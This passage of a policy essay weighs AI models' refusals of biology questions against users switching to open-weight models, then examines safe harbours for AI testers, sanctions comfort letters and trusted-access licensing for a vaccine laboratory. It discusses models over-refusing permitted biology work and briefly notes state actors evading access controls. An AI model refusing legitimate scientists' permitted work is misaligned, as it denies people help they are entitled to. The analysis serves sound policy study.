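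AI companies could measure this much better than outsiders can. When Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026, it could have checked whether biologists who had stopped using Fable 5 returned, and compared them with chemists or programmers over the same weeks. Usage logs would not show why someone had left or which model they had switched to, but a company could learn some of this from a short survey of former users.

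### What a refusal achieves when another model will answer

If users can switch, a refusal costs legitimate users less and prevents less harm. Take the earlier example, in which a benign answer is worth $10 and a harmful one does $1 million of damage on average. Let b be the share of the benefit that a legitimate user can get from another model, h the share of the harm that an attacker can do with it, and s the user's cost of switching. Blocking is then right when the chance p that a request is harmful satisfies

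p × (1 − h) × $1 million > (1 − p) × [(1 − b) × $10 + s]

Suppose the other model gives legitimate users 90% of the benefit and switching costs them $1. A refusal then costs them $2 instead of $10. What the company should do depends on how useful the other model is to an attacker:

| Share of the harm possible with the other model | Harm a refusal prevents | Block when p exceeds about |
|---|---|---|
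| No other model exists | $1 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| 90% | $100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100% | Nothing | Never |

Whether open-weight models favour a looser or stricter filter depends on how useful they are to scientists and to attackers. If scientists can switch to one with little loss but attackers can't, the company should block more, because its refusals do little damage to science and still hold back attackers. If the open-weight model is as useful to attackers as the company's own, refusals inconvenience scientists without protecting anyone.

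The saponin question belongs near the bottom of the table, since several open-weight models answered it well. A long project to redesign a virus may belong nearer the top, because a small difference in ability can compound over many steps. If one model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, the first finishes the project without an error 36% of the time and the second 12%.

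Defenders of strict filters can also point to attackers' behavior. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". These actors could have used an open-weight model without evading anything, so they apparently thought Claude was worth the trouble. This suggests that the leading models still offered something that open-weight models did not, though the actors may have wanted Claude for programming or general research. Anthropic did not take the five cases it disclosed as evidence that Claude was making a biological attack imminent.

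Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much any model helps an attacker. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* describes a series of experiments in which people with minimal training in biology used leading models to match or exceed PhD-level scientists at troubleshooting virology protocols. In another study, novices with a language model did not perform physical tasks, such as producing a virus, significantly better than novices using the internet. If a lack of laboratory skill stops most attackers, the best models' lead over others matters less for security, and so does refusing access to them.

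The lead over open-weight models may also be temporary. If they reach the same ability some months later, a refusal today delays an attacker until then. That delay is useful if others use the time, for instance to improve the checks on DNA orders. Delay is a weaker reason to refuse questions that open-weight models already answer.

Switching also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic found some of the suspicious users by searching its own models' stored traffic for signs of misuse, but no company sees the questions people ask an open-weight model running on a private computer. A company loses little useful information about attackers when its filter drives away many harmless biologists, but if the filter drives a suspicious user to a private model, the company loses the chance to notice what that user does next.

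Some researchers also can't switch tools as easily as others. All four open-weight models in the saponin comparison came from Chinese companies, and a government biodefence laboratory may not allow its staff to use them, while an attacker has no such rule to follow. Such a rule would raise s in the formula for some of the people who most need help with dangerous pathogens, but leave h unchanged.

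Rosetta Commons reports a concern that badly designed safeguards could hold back researchers in poorer settings, who rely on open-source software to study disease. An open model may be their main tool rather than a backup. If governments also restricted open-weight models, refusals by closed models would prevent more harm, but a scientist like the Lassa researcher would have no other model to use.

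## Safe harbours

Suppose a vaccine laboratory wants an AI model's help with a dangerous virus. The AI company may fear a lawsuit if someone at the laboratory misuses the answers, and the laboratory may fear losing its account for asking. A safe harbour, which protects anyone who meets its conditions, could ease both fears, but only if it covers both parties. If it covers only the laboratory, the company may still refuse to answer for fear of a lawsuit, and the laboratory could still lose its account if only the company is covered.

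Computer security testing provides useful precedents, because someone who looks for a flaw in order to report it does much the same things as a criminal hacker.

### Prosecutors and security research

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under this law (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Researchers do not have to apply for this protection, but they must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, try to avoid harming anyone, and use what they learn mainly to improve security.

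The policy offers only narrow protection. Krebs on Security's *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* (2022) reported that legal experts still advised caution, because researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and it doesn't stop private lawsuits. It guides prosecutors' discretion but doesn't change the law. The deputy attorney general said the department had never been interested in prosecuting such research. If that is true, the policy reduced researchers' fear of prosecution more than their actual risk of it.

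The policy still appeared to be in force in January 2026. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, said the policy gave researchers "the comfort to be able to do the testing". This is her impression rather than a measurement, and she has an interest in the matter because HackerOne runs programmes that invite outsiders to report flaws. She added that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For instance, someone who shows that a chatbot gives biased advice may not have found a security flaw. HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, but the department had issued no further guidance.

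### Copyright and AI testing

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, forbids people to get past digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress decides which uses to exempt, on the Copyright Office's advice. The Librarian renewed the exemption for security research in the latest round, in October 2024.

In that round, researchers asked for another exemption to test AI systems for bias and harmful output. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers (2024) cited an open letter in which more than 350 AI researchers and professionals said legal risks were having a chilling effect. NTIA, a government agency that the Copyright Office must consult, supported the request.

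The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research. According to HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, one reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred anyone. A Copyright Office official, quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), said the proposed research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw the decision as a partial win because the office had confirmed that common ways of testing AI don't violate section 1201.

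The 350 signatures are good evidence that researchers were worried, but weaker evidence that copyright law was the cause. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) blames AI companies' terms of service, which often prohibit safety research and threaten researchers with bans. A copyright exemption can't stop a company from closing an account. The exemptions granted in 2024 last three years, so researchers can apply again in 2027.

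### Testing for child-abuse imagery in Britain

In Britain, creating child sexual abuse imagery is illegal whatever the purpose, so a developer that tested whether its model could produce such images risked committing a crime. According to AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, most companies relied on indirect and imperfect methods instead. Direct testing was forbidden, so these companies were not over-complying, and only a change in the law could let them test directly.

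Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister telling the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers faced "significant legal jeopardy". Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now lets the government create a defence for authorised testers. The defence can cover offences involving child-abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

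The power to create this defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers can't use the defence until ministers write regulations, Parliament approves them and the government authorises each tester. No regulations appear to have followed by early December, so the direct tests seem as risky as before.

The British defence is also harder to get than the protection American security researchers have, because testers must ask for it. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations. They may have to pay fees, and the government can suspend them or fine them for breaking its conditions. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* cites the sensitivity of the material and the seriousness of the offences to justify a possible criminal penalty.

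The same Act makes it a crime to possess an AI model that someone has adapted to produce child-abuse images, although that offence is not yet in force. The UK Government's factsheet on the Act (2026) says that authorised testers could hold such models to study them. Legislators provided for this exemption at the same time as the ban, whereas the UN took years to add a general aid exemption to its asset freezes.

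Permission to test does not oblige developers to do so. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the Internet Watch Foundation welcomes the new power but wants the law to require testing before a model's release. Without that requirement, a developer that would rather not know what its model can produce can choose not to test it.

### What AI companies have promised testers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to independent researchers who test their models in good faith. Under a "legal safe harbor", the company would not sue them. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did.

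Longpre and co-authors knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Lawsuits were a less immediate threat, but when The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Much of their other evidence came from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They acknowledge that this evidence leaves out people who never started such research, the group a chilling effect would have stopped.

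In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and stop testing if they came across other people's data. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important point was that the company should not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision to their "sole discretion", so researchers could follow every rule and still lose their protection.

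OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026, HackerOne launched a standard version for the industry, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to waive some terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. Under HackerOne's guidance, an organisation shouldn't decide alone what counts as good faith, and can't remove the protection retroactively.

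HackerOne's safe harbour covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. If a hospital adopts it for a chatbot built on another company's model, the hospital can promise not to sue researchers, but the model's owner could presumably still close their accounts.

Adoption may also be slow. HackerOne's older safe harbour, for ordinary security research, dates from 2022, and the company calls it "widely adopted". pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in only 171 (29%) of the 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account, though this is a rough count. The AI safe harbour will probably spread more slowly, because new programmes get the older one by default but have to opt in to the one for AI.

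The largest AI companies have kept more control over outside testing. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI selects its own network of outside testers, and that Anthropic's disclosure policy covers testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public programme that accepts reports of safety and misuse risks even if they aren't security flaws, which partly achieves what Longpre and colleagues wanted (OpenAI, 2026).

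Researchers still describe gaps in safe harbour protection. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, compares its field to security research before safe harbours became established. Testing a chatbot through its programming interface is easier, but may miss how it behaves for ordinary users. Companies' terms restrict large-scale testing through the website. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that companies could promise protection by contract without waiting for a law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests writing a safe harbour into the agreement between a company and an outside evaluator, which would give the evaluator less reason to narrow the tests or soften the conclusions.

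### Bills that would protect developers

An AI company gives up little by promising not to sue researchers. Protecting the company itself from liability is more contentious, because it takes away other people's right to sue when a model harms them.

Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would make developers immune from civil lawsuits over their product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a description of the model and the specification for how it should behave. Particle.news' *Lummis Introduces RISE Act to Shield AI Developers From Lawsuits* reports that they would also have to update this documentation within 30 days of releasing a new version or finding a significant failure. They would get no immunity for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud,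 and the professional would remain responsible for the decision. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* showed the bill still in committee in mid-2026.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. It would have freed developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). To qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026). The bill was in a Senate committee in April, when experts told Fortune (2026) that it set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Illinois enacted a different law in 2026, with substantially the same core requirements as California's and New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety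 Law* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks from January 2028.

Neither bill would do much for a vaccine laboratory. The RISE Act covers errors, but the main danger in virology is a correct answer given to the wrong person. The Act also may not apply to a virologist at a research institute, who may not have a client. SB 3444 would have covered a wider range of disasters, but a company could have qualified for protection while refusing every virologist who asked for help.

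### A safe harbour for a vaccine laboratory

A better design would protect the company only when it serves an approved defender with reasonable care, and would also protect the laboratory's account. The table combines conditions from the existing schemes and applies them to an imagined laboratory developing a Lassa fever vaccine.

| Condition | What it means for the Lassa project | Who loses protection by breaking it |
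|---|---|---|
| Approved user | An outside body confirms who the laboratory is and which staff will use the model | The company, if it serves someone without approval |
| Agreed scope | Staff may ask about vaccine targets and mutations that evade antibodies, but not about making the virus spread more easily | Anyone who asks outside the scope, and the company if it knowingly answers |
| Security | Staff use named accounts and store hazardous results safely | The laboratory |
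| Monitoring | The company keeps records and investigates warning signs, and the laboratory reports unexpected dangers | Whichever of them fails to do so |
| Independent judgement | A panel settles disputes about good faith | The company, if it ignores the panel |

If a member of staff secretly uses the model to plan a more transmissible virus, that person loses all protection. The company keeps its protection if it checked the approval, watched for warning signs and acted on any it found. This would make the company more willing to serve the laboratory, since it can control its own conduct but not that of every scientist.

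The scope is the hardest condition to write, because some of what a vaccine designer needs to know, such as which mutations evade antibodies, is dual-use. If the agreement doesn't mention such questions, a cautious company will refuse to answer them, and the laboratory will be no better off where it most needs help.

The laboratory and the company would also face risks that this safe harbour doesn't cover. If the US government funds the laboratory, the July 2026 policy on high-risk research still applies, including its review board and possible five-year funding ban. The company would still have to obey an export order like the one issued in June 2026. Longpre and colleagues note that a company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges, so that protection would need a statute or at least a policy for prosecutors.

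### Where it would change a company's decision

Suppose the laboratory's business is worth $20,000 a year to the company. The company estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a $500 million legal judgement, an expected cost of $50,000, so it refuses to serve the laboratory. A safe harbour reduces that chance to 1 in 100,000, which lowers the expected cost to $5,000. Meeting the safe harbour's conditions costs another $5,000, so the total is $10,000 and the company gains by serving the laboratory.

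However, if the company also expects a disaster to cost it $500 million in lost business, and still puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, its expected cost rises by another $50,000 and it refuses. A statute cannot protect the company's reputation, and it would not reassure staff who are afraid of helping to cause a pandemic, no matter who pays for the damage.

These other concerns seem to explain most biology refusals, since the EU and US laws described earlier don't require companies to refuse particular questions, and companies under the same laws differ widely in how much they refuse. A legal safe harbour would therefore probably have little effect on everyday biology refusals, which a company can reduce on its own, as Anthropic did in August.

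The technical safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed for testers would keep their accounts open, but the filter could still block their questions. That may be enough for someone studying the filter, since a refusal is a result, but not for a vaccine designer, who needs the answer.

A safe harbour is better suited to legal risk created by a government order. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it couldn't verify everyone's nationality. The Commerce Department could have promised not to penalise a company that relied in good faith on a customer's signed declaration, much as OFAC lets banks rely on the information they ordinarily have. Anthropic might then have kept Mythos 5 available to its American partners, although some foreign users would have gained access too.

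### Bad actors and careless companies

One objection to safe harbours is that attackers would pose as researchers to gain protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection depends on a person's conduct, which a court or panel can examine afterwards. Anyone who breaks the law or the reporting rules is not protected, so malicious use is no less risky for attackers than before.

Judging researchers' conduct afterwards works well for most software testing, but less well for dangerous biology. Removing an attacker's legal protection doesn't take back the information they got from the model, and someone planning mass murder is unlikely to worry about a lawsuit. A safe harbour for hazardous biology therefore also needs checks before access, as in the British scheme. But Longpre and colleagues complained that existing access programmes favoured researchers with connections at the company,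 and a small laboratory abroad could be at a similar disadvantage with an approval body.

Critics also object that companies will take less care if nobody can sue them, and SB 3444 seems open to this objection. Suppose a company could prevent $5 million of expected harm to other people by spending $2 million on better checks. If it has to pay for the harm, it will buy the checks. If it can get immunity just by publishing a safety report, it saves $2 million by skipping them, and the exclusion for recklessness may not cover ordinary carelessness.

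The objection is much weaker if the checks are a condition of immunity, because a company that skipped them would again have to pay for the harm. But the company would have no legal reason to do more than the conditions require, so legislators would have to choose the right ones. They would also have to write them clearly, because a company that can't tell what counts as "reasonable monitoring" may over-comply with the safe harbour's conditions or decide that the protection isn't worth relying on.

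Legislators can't settle the conditions for testers for long because AI models change too quickly. The British government gave this as a reason for leaving the conditions to regulations and individual authorisations, which ministers can revise without a new Act. That makes a bad condition easier to correct, but a laboratory planning a five-year project can't be sure the same work will still be protected at the end.

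## Comfort letters

A comfort letter, unlike a safe harbour, is usually an authority's assurance to one recipient about one activity. In January 2020, for example, the US Treasury assured a Swiss bank that it could handle one payment for cancer drugs bound for Iran, and the payment went ahead.

Comfort letters have no fixed legal form, and they overlap with several other documents:

| Document | What the authority states | Does it change what is lawful? |
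|---|---|---|
| Licence | The holder may do something the rule otherwise forbids | Yes, within the licence's terms |
| Advisory opinion | How the authority reads the rule, on the facts the applicant supplied | No |
| No-action letter | Officials don't intend to pursue, or recommend pursuing, the described activity | No |
| Comfort letter | Either of the previous two, often less formally | No |

A comfort letter generally doesn't bind courts, other agencies or private plaintiffs, and the authority that issued it can withdraw it. It still has some legal value, because US courts have sometimes stopped the government from punishing people who reasonably relied on an official's assurance that their conduct was lawful. Someone who got the assurance by hiding important facts would be very unlikely to get the same protection.

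### Iran in 2016: reassurance without a letter

When the US and Europe lifted many of their sanctions on Iran in January 2016, European banks could legally do business there again. But American banks still could not, and dollar payments linked to Iran could not pass through the US financial system. The European banks asked the US Treasury for written assurances that it would not punish them. RFE/RL's *Banks Still Wary Of Doing Business With Iran Despite U.S. Urging* reports that Washington was reluctant because it didn't want to appear to be softening the remaining sanctions. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Banks cannot invest in Iran without US guarantees*, the banks also wanted a guarantee from the Justice Department, which Secretary of State John Kerry was unable or unwilling to obtain.

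Kerry reassured the banks in person instead, at the London meeting in May. Standard Chartered announced afterwards that it would not make any new transactions involving Iran. Deutsche Bank continued to restrict Iranian business, and RFE/RL found no bank at the meeting that announced plans to enter Iran.

Stuart Levey, HSBC's chief legal officer and a former senior Treasury official, pointed out in a Wall Street Journal article that Kerry's State Department played no meaningful role in enforcement decisions. Kerry was therefore offering comfort about a risk that other officials controlled. UANI, an advocacy group opposed to business with Iran, reprinted the article in *ICYMI* (2016).

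A week after the meeting, the US, British, French and German foreign ministers and the EU's foreign policy chief promised in writing not to "stand in the way of permitted business activity with Iran", as long as firms followed all applicable laws (Auswärtiges Amt, *Gemeinsames Statement der Außenminister Frankreichs, Großbritanniens, Deutschlands und der USA*, 2016). But the promise didn't address the banks' worry that the US authorities might later disagree that a given deal had been permitted.

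The ministers also offered "expeditious clarifications". But a sanctions lawyer said in Reuters' *For European banks, US assurances on Iran come with asterisks* that written guidance from OFAC on some questions could take a year or more. OFAC published further guidance for everyone on 8 June, which Wisconsin Project's *Treasury Gives New Guidance, but Banks Still Wary* describes as a restatement of existing policy.

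Some trade did resume. By May 2016 Iran had agreed to deals worth at least $37 billion with companies including Airbus and Peugeot, according to Reuters. These deals followed the lifting of sanctions and can't be attributed to the reassurances. Lawyers thought the deals would be difficult or impossible to carry out if large European banks refused to finance them.

The banks also hesitated because US policy might change. In Al Arabiya's *Kerry seeks to soothe European bank nerves over Iran trade* (2016), a banking source asked "What if Trump wins?" and worried that contracts might become unenforceable within months. Trump won, and in May 2018 the US withdrew from the nuclear agreement. OFAC's (2016) guidance on sanctions relief now carries a notice that it describes the rules only up to 8 May 2018. The fear was reasonable, though the change took two years and the US gave companies time to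 wind down their business.

General reassurance failed, but the banks never got the specific letters they had asked for, so the episode can't show whether those letters would have worked.

### Six payments through the Swiss channel

After the US restored its sanctions, hardly any bank would handle Swiss exporters' payments from Iran, even for medicine. Switzerland began work on a solution in late 2018. The Swiss government's *Payment mechanism for humanitarian supplies to Iran to take effect* (2020) explains how that solution, the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement, works. Exporters and banks give SECO, the Swiss economic affairs secretariat, detailed information about their Iranian partners and transactions. SECO checks the information and shares it with the US Treasury, which assures the bank that US law allows it to process the payments.

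The pilot payment, on 27 January 2020, was for about €2.3 million of cancer and transplant drugs. Novartis exported the drugs and Banque de Commerce et de Placements in Geneva handled the payment, according to the law firm MME (2020). The arrangement was not yet in force, so the U.S. Department of the Treasury gave its assurance for that one transaction. A month later, the Treasury declared the channel fully operational (*United States and Switzerland Finalize the Swiss Humanitarian Trade Arrangement*, 2020).

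In July 2020 the Swiss foreign ministry told Swissinfo that it had approved several companies and expected the first transactions shortly, and blamed the pandemic for the delay. By late 2023 the channel had handled only five payments after the pilot, according to figures SECO gave Swissinfo. The six payments totalled €5.1 million, so the later five averaged about €560,000.

This figure suggests that few companies found the assurance worth the trouble, though it excludes any Swiss medical trade with Iran under the ordinary exemptions, which exporters could still use without going through the channel. The Daily Beast reported that the channel's compliance requirements were deliberately strict, to satisfy the US that Iran would not divert the money. Moret blames weak political support and continuing fear of US sanctions.

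An assurance can lower the risk of a penalty and still leave the bank unwilling to handle a payment. In the earlier example, a bank earns $200 on a payment, spends $150 on checks and expects penalties of $100 on average. If a letter cuts the expected penalties to $10 but adds $50 of reporting, the total cost falls from $250 to $210, which is still more than the bank earns, so it refuses. The same paperwork would matter much less on a payment that earned the bank $2,000.

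### Syrian salaries and German refineries

In January 2025, weeks after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad, the US issued a six-month general licence for transactions with Syria's governing institutions. Qatar wanted to help pay Syrian public employees but held the money back. A US official quoted in Reuters' *US sanctions hold up Qatari support for Syria* said the reason was ambiguity over US sanctions. If the licence already covered the salaries, Qatar was over-complying.

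In May, the US approved Qatar's plan to finance Syrian salaries, three sources told Reuters (*US greenlights Qatar’s financing of Syrian salaries*, Middle East Online). Qatar would provide $29 million a month for three months through the UN Development Programme. The money could go only to civilian employees outside the interior and defence ministries. Two people expected OFAC to send a letter "imminently" confirming that the plan was exempt, though OFAC doesn't appear to have published one.

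The effect of such a letter is hard to judge. On 23 May OFAC issued a much broader licence that effectively suspended its Syria sanctions, according to Latham & Watkins' *United States Eases OFAC Sanctions on Syria*. UNDP's *Qatar Fund for Development and the Saudi Fund for Development Launch Joint Initiative* (2025) announced $89 million for Syrian salaries in September, close to the $87 million that Qatar's three months would have cost. By then Saudi Arabia had joined Qatar as a donor, and four months had passed since the US approval. The money may have depended more on the broader licence, or on negotiations between the donors, than on any letter.

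The German case is better documented. In October 2025 the US imposed sanctions on Rosneft, the Russian oil company. Rosneft's two German subsidiaries, which the German government had controlled since 2022, held stakes in three refineries. *Derogation of Rosneft's German assets from US sanctions* (Kędzierski, 2025) says that many of the refineries' partners, mainly banks, reportedly planned to suspend cooperation on 21 November, when the sanctions took effect. They feared secondary sanctions, which the US uses against foreign firms that deal with those it has sanctioned. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said it was unclear whether the German business even needed an exemption, according to Bloomberg's *Merz Expects US Will Exempt Rosneft's German Unit From Sanctions* (2025).

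On 27 October the US gave Germany a "letter of comfort" recognising that Rosneft's German business was fully separate from its Russian parent, according to European Pravda's *German Rosneft subsidiary exempted from Trump's new energy sanctions* (2025). Two days later the Treasury issued a general licence valid until 29 April 2026, Reuters reported. Because the licence followed so soon, nobody can tell whether the banks would have accepted the letter alone.

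The refineries kept operating, but as April approached, some contractors reportedly refused to sign agreements that ran beyond the licence's expiry. This also affected crude oil orders, which refineries place weeks ahead. Even a licence, which is legally stronger than a comfort letter, reassured some partners only up to its expiry date. On 5 March 2026 the US made the exemption indefinite, a week after Germany gave its control of the business a new legal basis. OSW's *The indefinite derogation of Rosneft’s German assets from US sanctions* (2026) judges that this stabilised the refineries.

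### Why some assurances moved banks

The Swiss pilot is the only case in which a specific payment clearly followed a written assurance about that payment. The assurance covered one bank, one seller and one shipment, and it came from the department that enforces the sanctions. A bank relying on Kerry's words in 2016 would still have had to find out for itself whether an Iranian customer secretly belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force under US sanctions.

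But each specific assurance covers very little trade. The Treasury can't easily study every shipment of antibiotics as closely as it studied the Novartis one, and exporters have to supply the details each time. Published guidance reaches everyone, but it may not satisfy banks. The Charity & Security Network complained that OFAC's 2023 fact sheet for aid groups lacked the "force of law" and the legal assurances banks would need to stop de-risking.

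Comfort letters are better suited to single sales than to investment, unless the authority also promises not to punish what a firm did before the assurance was withdrawn. A bank can process a medicine payment in days, so a future president has little chance to withdraw the assurance before the bank has finished. A ten-year loan to an Iranian factory would run through at least two US presidential elections, so a withdrawal before the loan ends is more likely.

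The successful cases may also make comfort letters look more effective than they are, because officials write them for business they want to happen. The Treasury described the first Swiss transactions as a demonstration that the channel worked. When officials are less keen on the business, vagueness can suit them. Reuters observed that ambiguity often strengthens sanctions by scaring firms away from America's adversaries.

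### A letter for a vaccine laboratory

Several US authorities could reassure an AI company that wants to serve a laboratory working on a dangerous virus, but each could speak only for its own powers:

| Authority | Question its letter could answer |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department | Does access for the laboratory's foreign staff need an export licence? |
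| Justice Department | Would it prosecute the company or laboratory over the agreed use? |
| Federal Trade Commission | Would it treat the arrangement as an unfair business practice? |
| National Institutes of Health, or another funder | Does the project fall under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research? |
| California's or New York's attorney general | Is the access consistent with the company's published safety framework? |

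Suppose the imagined Lassa fever laboratory has twelve staff, three of them foreign nationals. The company fears another order like the one that closed Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, so it asks BIS for a letter. A useful one might contain these terms:

- The letter names the company, the laboratory and the twelve users.
- It covers questions about vaccine targets and mutations that evade antibodies, through a model that stays on the company's servers.
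- BIS states that this use needs no export licence under current rules. If the rules change, it will not penalise use during the following 60 days.
- The company keeps records and reports any request outside the agreed scope within three days.
- The letter lasts three years and also covers later versions of the model, provided that the company keeps the same safeguards.

The 60 days would be the most valuable term, because in June Anthropic had only hours to work out whom it could still serve. BIS would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and a broad one would make the term nearly worthless.

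As with a safe harbour, the company could still refuse because of its other costs. The reporting terms add to those costs, and heavy reporting could deter the company, as it may have deterred exporters from using the Swiss channel.

No export order on these models was in force in early December 2026, so a BIS letter would mostly guard against future trouble. Like a safe harbour, it would have little effect on a biology filter that the company runs under its own policy.

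The closest thing to a comfort letter for an AI model so far is Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let more than 100 named organisations use Claude Mythos 5 again. Access returned quickly, much as the Swiss pilot payment did. But the letter removed a licence requirement, so Anthropic didn't have to rely on a promise of leniency.

### The antitrust comparison

AI companies already want official reassurance about antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They worry that it might forbid them to take safety measures together. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce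 published in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

There is a good case for guidance, because an exemption broad enough to cover any "safety" agreement could also protect companies that delayed new products together to keep prices high. The Justice Department already issues business review letters, in which it states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter could allow AI companies to warn each other about users who seem to be planning a biological attack, while excluding any discussion of prices or release dates.

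However, the lawsuit in the Associated Press report came from chatbot subscribers, who alleged that AI leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement. A letter from the Justice Department would not have stopped them from suing, although it might have helped the companies' defence. A company that mainly fears lawsuits from customers would therefore need a change in the law, though guidance may be enough for one that mainly fears regulators.

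Joint measures could also spread over-refusal. If companies shared warnings about suspicious users, one company's mistake about a virologist could lead all of them to close that person's accounts, much as one bank's suspicion can stop a payment that several banks have to handle. A letter approving shared warnings should therefore require a way to correct false ones.

### Slow, private and easier for large firms

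Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. If BIS took a year to answer a request, as OFAC sometimes did, a letter about one named version would arrive after the company had replaced it. A letter could also cover later versions, but officials would then be approving models they hadn't seen. An official also has little to gain from signing, because the public would blame that official for an accident and probably give the vaccine's inventors all the credit for a success.

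A private letter doesn't help other laboratories with the same question if they never see it. Participants in the Swiss channel report their business partners under confidentiality agreements, which is reasonable for trade secrets. But authorities could still publish their reasoning without names or hazardous details. This would help other applicants and let outsiders check whether officials treat similar cases alike.

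Large organisations also find it easier to get an answer. Germany lobbied Washington for months over the refineries and hurried a law through parliament. Merz met Trump two days before the US made the exemption indefinite. A university group with a small grant can't do the same. An AI company might apply on behalf of a drug company that spends millions on its models, but tell the university group that the paperwork isn't worth it.

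Letters may make ordinary permission look inadequate. Reuters found that banks often needed written assurances for transactions tied even indirectly to Iran, and governments sought further guarantees for Syria even though a general licence already existed. If AI companies expected a letter for every virology customer, a laboratory without one could lose access to AI for work that no rule forbids. The US Treasury tried to avoid this in 2020 by stating that the Swiss channel was voluntary and that the existing exemptions still applied. A letter to an AI company should likewise make clear that other laboratories don't need one.

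## Clearer licensing and trusted access

A licence can do more for a scientist than a comfort letter, because it permits something the scientist could not otherwise do. Biologists who want an AI model's full help with a dangerous virus mostly need permission from the AI company, since the company usually imposed the restriction itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to give that permission through trusted access programmes, which offer vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

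### What makes a licence clear

A strict licence can still be clear, and a generous one can be so unpredictable that nobody dares to plan around it. Five features make a licence easier to use:

- Published criteria let a laboratory judge its chances before it spends weeks on an application. They also let outsiders check that similar applicants get similar answers.
- A deadline prevents refusal by silence. A laboratory that hears nothing for six months can't use the model, but it has no decision to challenge either.
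- Reasons for a refusal tell the applicant what to fix, whether that is a missing document or the project itself.
- An appeal to someone who did not make the first decision corrects mistakes. It also gives the first reviewer a reason to take care over refusals.
- Reliance means that holders who keep to the terms are safe from punishment and won't lose the permission without warning. Without that assurance, a holder's partners may hold back too, as some contractors of Rosneft's German refineries reportedly did.

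Some of these features can help attackers, because an attacker who learns exactly why an application failed can write a better one. A licensing body could reduce the problem by publishing the evidence it requires but not how it checks that evidence, and by giving its reasons in broad terms.

### Case-by-case and standing permission

Case-by-case permission requires approval for each applicant, while standing permission covers anyone who meets published conditions, as the US general licences for humanitarian aid do. For the imagined Lassa fever laboratory, the two might work like this:

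| | Case-by-case licence | Standing licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the model | The twelve people named in the licence | Staff of any laboratory that meets the conditions |
| When work starts | After approval | When the laboratory files a declaration |
| Who judges the project | The authority, beforehand | The laboratory, with audits afterwards |
| A new colleague arrives | The laboratory applies to add them | The laboratory checks them and adds them |
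| Main weakness | Delay and unexplained refusals | An attacker can file a false declaration |

False declarations are a serious problem in virology, because an audit can't take back what an attacker has learned. An AI company could limit the danger by accepting only laboratories that another authority has already checked, such as US laboratories registered to hold select agents. A standing licence could give any registered laboratory same-day access to a less restricted model for its registered work. This arrangement would exclude foreign laboratories and American groups that study viruses only on computers and so have nothing to register.

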